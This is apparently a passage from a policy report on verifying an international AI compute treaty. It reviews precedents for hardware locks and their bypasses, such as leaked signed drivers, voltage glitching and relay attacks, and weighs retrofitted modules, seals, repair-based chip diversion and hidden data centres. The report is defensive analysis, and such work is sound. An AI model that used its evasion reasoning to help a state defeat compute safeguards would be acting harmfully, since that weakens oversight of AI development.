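### NVIDIA's limit on mining

The nearest precedent on a chip similar to an AI accelerator is NVIDIA's mining limiter. In 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying so many gaming cards that gamers struggled to find them, NVIDIA released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that roughly halved the card's speed when it detected Ethereum mining. The company said the card's driver, chip and firmware checked each other to prevent anyone from removing the limiter.

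Miners had a direct financial reason to remove NVIDIA's limit on mining speed, but within weeks of introducing it, NVIDIA itself published a developer driver that left it out in some configurations. The driver carried a genuine signature, so the cards accepted it. NVIDIA withdrew the file, but copies were already circulating. It then changed the limiter on later cards so that they wouldn't work with the old driver. Mining software gradually recovered part of the lost speed, and by 2022 some developers claimed their programs recovered all of it.

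In the first failure, one faulty official release weakened the lock for any owner who kept that release, so the danger described earlier for licensing firmware is real.

The later failure is relevant to rules that allow some kinds of work and forbid others. The limiter had to detect mining from how the card was used, and miners could change their programs until the limiter no longer detected it. A limit on total computation avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the computation is for.

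### Locks that held

Microsoft's Xbox One shows how much careful design can improve on these results. Microsoft needed the console's lock to prevent piracy and cheating, and pirates and hobbyists had both broken the protections on its previous console. The Xbox One went on sale in November 2013, and nobody publicly broke its hardware defences until March 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack at a conference.

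The attack disturbs the processor's supply voltage while the console runs its first start-up code. According to an account reproduced in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026), Gaasedelen had to land two precisely timed disturbances in succession and build new tools because he couldn't observe what was happening inside the chip. An attack on the reset signal had worked on the console's predecessor, according to TechSpot, but was not possible on this one. Microsoft can't repair the fault in consoles already sold, because the start-up code is fixed in the silicon. But the attack works only on the original version of the console, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes it as impractical for widespread use.

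The console's security design went unbroken for years even though parts of it were public. Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived* (2026) notes that a Microsoft engineer gave a presentation on the console's security in 2019, more than six years before it was broken. The immobilizer ciphers, by contrast, relied on secrecy and failed soon after researchers figured out how they worked. This is encouraging for a treaty, because its members would insist on inspecting the verification module's design.

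The twelve years shouldn't be read as a period of constant, determined effort, though, because hobbyists had less reason to attack the console. Microsoft let owners run their own programs in a separate developer mode, and many of the console's games were also available on ordinary computers.

Even so, an accelerator lock might not have to last that long. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new chips displace old ones in frontier AI development within about four years. If a state took five years to defeat a lock, most of the chips it could then unlock would be outdated, unless the next generation had the same fault.

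The most demanding locks are probably those on American nuclear weapons. The United States began fitting coded locks, called permissive action links, in the early 1960s, when many of its weapons were stationed in allied countries. It wanted to prevent allied soldiers or a rogue officer from using one without authorization. The general principle is public. Designers place the lock deep inside the weapon and tie it to parts that the weapon needs, so that removing it requires dismantling and rebuilding the weapon. Petrie's off-switches would apply a similar idea to a chip.

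No successful bypass of the weapons' locks is publicly known, but the detailed designs and the results of any attacks by the government's own specialists are secret. Soldiers also guard the weapons, so a lock only has to delay a thief until somebody recovers the weapon, whereas nobody would recover an accelerator from a state that already owns it.

### What the record leaves out

People write about broken locks more often than about locks that work until they go out of production, especially when the broken lock was reputed to be unbreakable. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers break 20 of 100 locks, and that people write about 90 percent of the broken ones and 10 percent of the others. A reader would know of 18 failures and 8 successes, and might conclude that 69 percent of locks fail, when the true share is 20 percent.

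Some locks also remain unbroken because nobody tried to break them. A poorly secured lock can survive if the product has little resale value or the lock annoys few people. A treaty module would not have this protection, because a state might badly want to remove it.

Some failures are also missing from the public record. USENIX (2015), an association that runs computer security conferences, explains that the Megamos researchers withdrew their paper in 2013 after the High Court in London prohibited its publication, and that it appeared two years later. Verdult and Garcia say that police had already told them of thefts nobody could explain, so criminals may have had a working method before the researchers did. Intelligence agencies have even more reason to keep a successful attack secret. A published case therefore shows only the latest date by which a lock had been broken, and somebody may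 have broken it much earlier.

### Hobbyists and states

Bono and colleagues estimated that a thief would need a PC and a few hundred dollars' worth of equipment to exploit their attack, and Gaasedelen had no access to Microsoft's internal documents. A state could spend millions, recruit an employee of the manufacturer and work on hundreds of samples at once. If small teams defeated most commercial locks with so few resources, a lock of ordinary commercial quality would be unlikely to stop a government.

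On the other hand, the most damaging breaks spread by copying. An altered program or a leaked driver costs nothing to reproduce, and a cartridge with an imitation lockout chip works in any console it is plugged into. If a treaty module has no weakness of this kind, the owner has to alter each board separately. A covert adversary must also hide the work, which people who modify their own consoles at home don't have to do. If each altered accelerator had a 1 in 1,000 chance (an invented figure) of exposing the scheme, through a technician who talks or a random inspection, altering 100 would carry about a 10 percent chance of exposure, and altering 5,000 would carry more than a 99 percent chance.

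An online check can add to that risk. Bono and colleagues used an imitated chip to buy petrol through SpeedPass, a payment system that used the same kind of chip as the car keys. The company could spot unusual purchases and cancel a copied chip, while a car had no such check and accepted any correct answer. A module that reports to inspectors could expose a clone in the same way if both the clone and the original appeared in the records, but this would not work against an adversary who had openly cut the connection.

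A treaty's budget could also cover better parts. One percent of the roughly $52,000 accelerator price mentioned earlier is $520, about ten times the cost of an immobilizer. The comparison with cheap consumer locks therefore underestimates both the hardware and the attacker.

### Which weaknesses a new design could avoid

The cases fall into a few groups. Some of the weaknesses come from saving money or relying on secrecy, while others would exist in any device that its owner can take apart:

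| Weakness | Cases | What a new design could do | What the owner could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removable check | Dongles; the chip in the NES console | Put the check in the accelerator's die or signed firmware | Remove any check that sits outside the accelerator |
| Shared or predictable secret | NES cartridges; Toyota, Kia and Hyundai keys | Use signatures and a random key for each device | Extract keys one at a time |
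| Weak cipher | DST40, Hitag2, Megamos Crypto | Use a standard cipher with a long key | Nothing through the cipher itself, as far as anyone knows |
| Relay | Keyless cars; pay-TV card sharing | Time the replies, or encrypt the work itself | Move the accelerator a short distance, or show the sensors a decoy |
| Leaked key or software | The NES chip's blueprints; NVIDIA's driver | Require several signatures and block faulty releases | Bribe an insider, or keep using a faulty release |
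| Physical disturbance | Xbox One | Repeat checks and detect disturbances | Make unlimited attempts in private |

Most of the immobilizer failures came from weak ciphers and predictable keys. A competent modern design would have neither, so those failures should not count as evidence against treaty modules. Leaks are harder to rule out because they depend on people, but shared control of the signing keys would make them less likely.

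Removal, relaying and physical disturbance are different because the owner has the device. If the accelerator does not itself check for the module, removing the module is enough to defeat it, and the NES suggests that good cryptography in the module would not prevent this. If the accelerator does check, the owner would need a physical attack much like the one on the Xbox One, which took a skilled specialist and has to be repeated on every machine. No public case shows how quickly a government could carry out such an attack on 100,000 accelerators.

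## Can modules be added to accelerators already in use?

When the European Union made immobilizers compulsory in new cars, Dutch thieves turned to older ones. Similarly, a government that wants to cheat on a treaty could use accelerators sold before it. The treaty's members could wait until those accelerators are obsolete or try to add modules to them.

### How many accelerators need a module

The 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite are probably H100-equivalents, because the number fits the totals Epoch AI publishes in that unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts each model by its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so one Google TPUv7 accelerator counts as about 2.3 H100s, while older and weaker models count as less than one. The number of physical devices could therefore be quite different.

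The total is also growing fast. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported the earlier figure in January 2026. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives these shipments for the last quarter of 2025:

| Maker | H100-equivalents shipped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
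| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

That is about 4.5 million in three months. If shipments merely held steady, the total would have reached almost 34 million by the end of September 2026.

Nobody seems to have published a count of accelerators by country. Epoch AI tracks who owns them, not where they are, and American companies often build data centres abroad. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned about 1.12 million H100-equivalents, or 5.5 percent of the total, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI has traced only about 3 million H100-equivalents, or 15 percent of the total, to particular large data centres. The true share in large sites is probably much higher, because Epoch AI's count includes only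 sites it can confirm from public sources.

This concentration makes a retrofit easier, since agreements with five American companies would cover most of the hardware. But accelerator designs differ between makers, so a treaty would need several versions of the module, including one for Huawei's accelerators.

### Where a module or seal could go

Engineers could replace a part, add a card, change the firmware or put a seal around the hardware:

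| Route | What it can observe | What it can block | Whose help it needs | How an owner could bypass it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement NIC | Traffic between racks, perhaps accelerator memory | Traffic between racks | Data-centre operator, NIC maker | Reinstall an ordinary NIC or use other links |
| Replacement management module | Power use and other board readings | Perhaps power and resets | Operator, perhaps the board's maker | Supply false readings or reinstall the original |
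| Card in a free PCIe slot | Accelerator memory, if the system allows it | Nothing | Operator, sometimes NVIDIA | Remove the card or falsify what it reads |
| Firmware update | The accelerator's internal state | The accelerator itself | Accelerator maker | Refuse the update, exploit a flaw or attack the signature check |
| Sealed tray | Opening of the tray | Nothing, unless opening it destroys the chips | Operator, server maker | Open it without a trace, or openly |
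| Sealed rack | Opening of the rack | The same as a tray | Operator, rack maker | The same as a tray |
| Sealed building | People and equipment going in and out | Secret removal of accelerators | Operator, host government | Hide equipment before sealing, or expel the inspectors |

Adding a card in a free slot would disturb the data centre least. Petrie and Aarne note that each tray of an NVIDIA rack has eight slots for storage drives, and that operators may not use them all. The management module is also easy to replace because it follows an industry standard, DC-SCM, although NVIDIA's version is slightly smaller. The NIC is more useful for controlling large clusters, but it affects performance, so Petrie and Aarne expect this option to require much closer cooperation from operators and manufacturers.

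A retrofit needs both a module to measure what the accelerator computes and a seal to show that nobody has tampered with the module's connections. Larger seals are quicker to design because they don't have to fit around a particular chip and its cooling. Petrie and Aarne point out that, in the extreme case, the secure enclosure could be the entire data centre.

Nuclear inspectors already use some of the necessary equipment. Avellar and Grunewald describe cameras in tamper-indicating containers, and a system that adds laser scanners to detect movement around guarded items. The scanners make it harder to fool inspectors with AI-generated video, because a cheat would have to falsify the video and the scanner data at once. Older seals are less reliable. Petrie and Aarne cite research showing that people can defeat some Cold War designs, though doing so unnoticed on a large share of a data centre's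 accelerators would be difficult.

Koopmanschap and Barten rely mainly on controlling the buildings that house the accelerators. Under an arrangement they adopt from earlier work, a country moves all its accelerators into monitored facilities, where inspectors have continuing physical access and the operator can cut the power at a single point. This could begin before anyone finishes a module. However, inspectors would need permanent access to sensitive sites, and the operator might not cut the power if its government told it not to.

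### Waiting for new chips

Petrie and Aarne's estimates for redesigning accelerators and displacing the old ones, given earlier, add up to 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day manufacturers start work. Ansari cites CNAS for a similar total of 5.5 to 8 years.

A retrofit could take 2 to 4 years if the parts are easy to integrate. That range slightly overlaps the range for a redesign, so a slow retrofit could finish after a fast redesign. If integration is difficult, Petrie and Aarne expect that everyone would have to wait for new accelerators.

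Today's accelerators will also provide a shrinking share of total computing power. Petrie and Aarne report that NVIDIA's installed computing power grows about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, the accelerators now in use would provide 19 percent of the total after two years and 8 percent after three. By the time it was ready, a module designed only for current accelerators wouldn't fit most of the hardware it was meant to control, so its designers would have to plan for accelerators that don't exist yet.

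Old accelerators can still be dangerous after newer ones overtake them. If a treaty limits training to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, 100,000 H100s could exceed the limit in three days, whether in 2026 or 2030. Countries that can't buy the newest chips may also depend on old ones for longer, and Petrie and Aarne think a retrofit may be especially important in those countries.

Treaty members therefore have good reason to pursue both. The retrofit would cover the years before new chips become the norm, and would remain useful afterwards for older chips still in use.

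### The research plan and its 2027 target

Petrie and Aarne break down the work in their proposed $10 million to $100 million programme as follows:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Study of existing NICs as guarantee processors | 2–4 |
| New open-source guarantee processor | 10–40 |
| System for recording and checking computations | About 20 |
| Tools to translate existing programs for that system | About 4 |
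| Automatic checks of basic rules | 4 |
| Checks of more complicated rules | 10 or more |

The total is 52 to 92 person-years, or somewhat more. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, salaries would be $16 million to $28 million, so the larger budgets could also cover manufacturing chips and paying people to attack them. Petrie and Aarne give no figure for combining the results into one working system.

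Recording the computations is the most ambitious part. The accelerator or its CPU would send the module a record of each operation as it happened, and the module would check a sample of these records against the accelerator's memory and network traffic. Inspectors could then learn whether a workload followed the rules without having to see the model. Petrie and Aarne say this approach needs significant research, and suggest the easier alternative of guessing the type of workload from its code and usage patterns.

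In April 2025 they wanted systems ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build by 2030. But they estimated that an easy retrofit would take 2 to 4 years, which meant between April 2027 and April 2029. A year later, Ansari still found no working prototype. If a fully funded project began at the end of 2026, the same estimate would mean an easy retrofit between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030.

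The 2027 target is therefore no longer realistic for the full design, though it still is for simpler measures. Avellar and Grunewald describe inspections, remote video checks and delay-based location checks that authorities could introduce in about a year, and operators could fit seals and meters in a similar time.

The delay matters because makers keep shipping more accelerators. In late 2025, they were shipping at a rate of 18 million H100-equivalents a year, almost as many as they had sold in total by then.

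### Fitting modules at a site with 100,000 accelerators

A site with 100,000 accelerators in NVIDIA's 72-accelerator racks has about 1,389 racks and 25,000 trays. Nobody seems to have published how long it takes to fit a module and seal to a tray. The example below uses these assumptions:

- Two technicians need an hour per tray to remove it, replace its NICs, seal it and put it back.
- The whole rack is off during this work and for six hours of tests afterwards.
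- Crews work on 20 racks at a time.

Each rack would then be out of use for 24 hours, and the site would be finished in 70 days. The work would require about 90 technicians a day on eight-hour shifts, plus nine inspectors a day if each inspector could watch five crews.

At any moment, 1,440 accelerators would be off, or 1.4 percent of the site. The total loss would be 2.4 million accelerator-hours, the same as closing the site for one day. That is worth $4.8 million at the illustrative price of $2 an hour used earlier. If each tray took three hours instead of one, the work would take 174 days and the loss would equal two and a half days of the site's output.

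The modules themselves would probably cost more than the installation. At an assumed $1,000 per accelerator, they would cost $100 million, about 2 percent of the accelerators' $5.2 billion cost at the B200 price reported earlier. That is within the extra cost that Petrie and Aarne guess operators would accept.

Installation is manageable at a large site whose owner cooperates. Small sites would take more effort per accelerator, since inspectors would have to travel to each site, and older servers come in many different layouts.

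### Repairs open the seals

A site with 100,000 accelerators would have about 54 interruptions a day at the rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3 in 2024. Repairs are much rarer. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45 percent of the accelerators a year. At that rate, technicians would replace about 450 a year at the site with 100,000.

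Technicians also have to open racks to repair cables, memory and cooling. If we assume that one interruption in ten requires opening the hardware, the site would have about 1,970 openings a year. If each tray had its own seal, fewer than 8 percent of trays would need opening in a year. If seals were placed on whole racks instead, the average rack would need opening 1.4 times a year, and about three-quarters of racks would have their seal broken at least once. Broken rack seals would be so common that they would be weak evidence of tampering unless an inspector had attended the repair.

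The owner could also use replacement to divert accelerators, by reporting a working one as broken, installing a new one in its place and using the old one elsewhere. Current racks make this easier because two accelerators share a board. If technicians replace the entire board, each genuine failure also removes an accelerator that may still work.

Inspectors could look for an unusually high failure rate, but they don't know what rate is normal. At 0.45 percent, a fleet of 1,056 accelerators has fewer than five replacements a year, and newer racks run hotter and pack their chips more tightly. Inspectors would find it hard to disprove an owner's claim that the rate was 1 percent. If the true rate were 0.45 percent, the owner could divert 550 accelerators a year from this site. After four years the owner would have 2,200, which could perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about four months even if they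 were no faster than H100s.

The best safeguard is to collect every part that is removed. Inspectors could take the old board when they approve the new one, then test it or watch it being destroyed. A dead accelerator can't sign a message to prove its identity, and serial-number labels are easy to forge, so inspectors would have to examine the chip itself. The owner might object that a foreign inspector could recover data from the board, which is a reason to destroy it on site.

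### Accelerators that inspectors don't know about

An accelerator that isn't on the inspectors' list never gets a module, and public estimates are too rough to show what is missing from the list. Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have 90 percent confidence intervals that span a factor of about two. A 5 percent error in the total would be a million H100-equivalents, about as many chips as Koopmanschap and Barten think might remain unaccounted for. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract retired chips, so an owner could falsely claim to have scrapped accelerators.

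Manufacturers have better records, but these mainly cover the first sale. An accelerator may pass from NVIDIA to a server builder, then to a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Avellar and Grunewald consider it impractical to follow every chip along this chain, particularly abroad. American export records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, but not how many it still has. The exception is one group of approved foreign data centres, which must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

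Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of serial numbers and owners. Officials would pick numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. A treaty body could do the same with its own offices. As with random inspections, about 300 requests would probably expose an owner who had lost 1 percent of his registered chips. The requests would not detect chips that were never registered.

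Finding unlisted accelerators therefore requires searching for hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites have difficulty with small sites because their cooling equipment looks ordinary. A site with 10,000 H100s needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a 2,000-square-metre building. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling units resemble those on hospitals and hotels. This is a serious gap, because 10,000 H100s can perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 29 days.

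If the treaty also tracked new chips, the number of hidden accelerators would at least stop growing. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such tracking feasible because TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips and only three companies make high-bandwidth memory. The search for hidden accelerators would then matter most when the treaty began. Offering amnesty to owners who declare unlisted accelerators and rewards to employees who report them would probably uncover more small sites than satellites could.

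### What a retrofit can do when a state breaks the treaty

Once engineers have developed the parts, a retrofit can give inspectors evidence about how declared accelerators are being used. Seals can show that nobody has rewired the accelerators, while power meters and NICs can reveal large undeclared training runs. This could be enough to make cheating risky for a covert adversary if inspectors return regularly.

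A retrofit offers much less protection against a government that breaks the treaty openly. If two technicians can install a module in an hour, they can probably remove it in an hour too. In the example above, removal would take about 50,000 hours of work, which 1,000 technicians could finish in just over six days. Each rack would be usable again as soon as the work on that rack was done. Inspectors should take away the old NICs, because the state would need ordinary NICs to replace the modules, but these are widely available.

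If the module only observes, the state doesn't have to remove it. A building seal gives no further protection once the state has expelled the inspectors.

Licensing firmware could make existing accelerators resist attack for longer if their makers agreed to write it. An enclosure that destroys the accelerator if someone tampers with it could also do this, but nobody has shown that one works at this scale. A new chip with the check built into its circuits is the best prospect for accelerators that won't run after a state breaks the treaty, even if the state's engineers have years to attack them.

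### A year-long pilot at a working data centre

The most useful experiment would fit modules and tray seals to about 5,000 accelerators in ordinary commercial use, ideally from two makers, and keep them there for a year. It would measure:

- the minutes of work per tray;
- the slowdown in real workloads;
- the number of false alarms;
- the number of times technicians had to break a seal.

At a replacement rate of 0.45 percent, technicians would replace about 22 accelerators, which is enough to estimate the true rate to within roughly 40 percent. Including more sites would reduce that margin of error.

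One team should try to cheat, for example by secretly removing 20 accelerators during the year and hiding this by reporting them as broken, substituting replicas or leaving them off the original list. The inspectors would know that cheating might occur, but not when or how. If they missed several, the treaty would need tighter control of repairs before it relied on seals.

At the end, another team should remove the modules from a few racks and return the accelerators to full speed as quickly as possible. If this took hours per rack, a retrofit would be suitable only for gathering evidence. If it took weeks, even with practice, the retrofit could also give other governments time to respond to an open breach.
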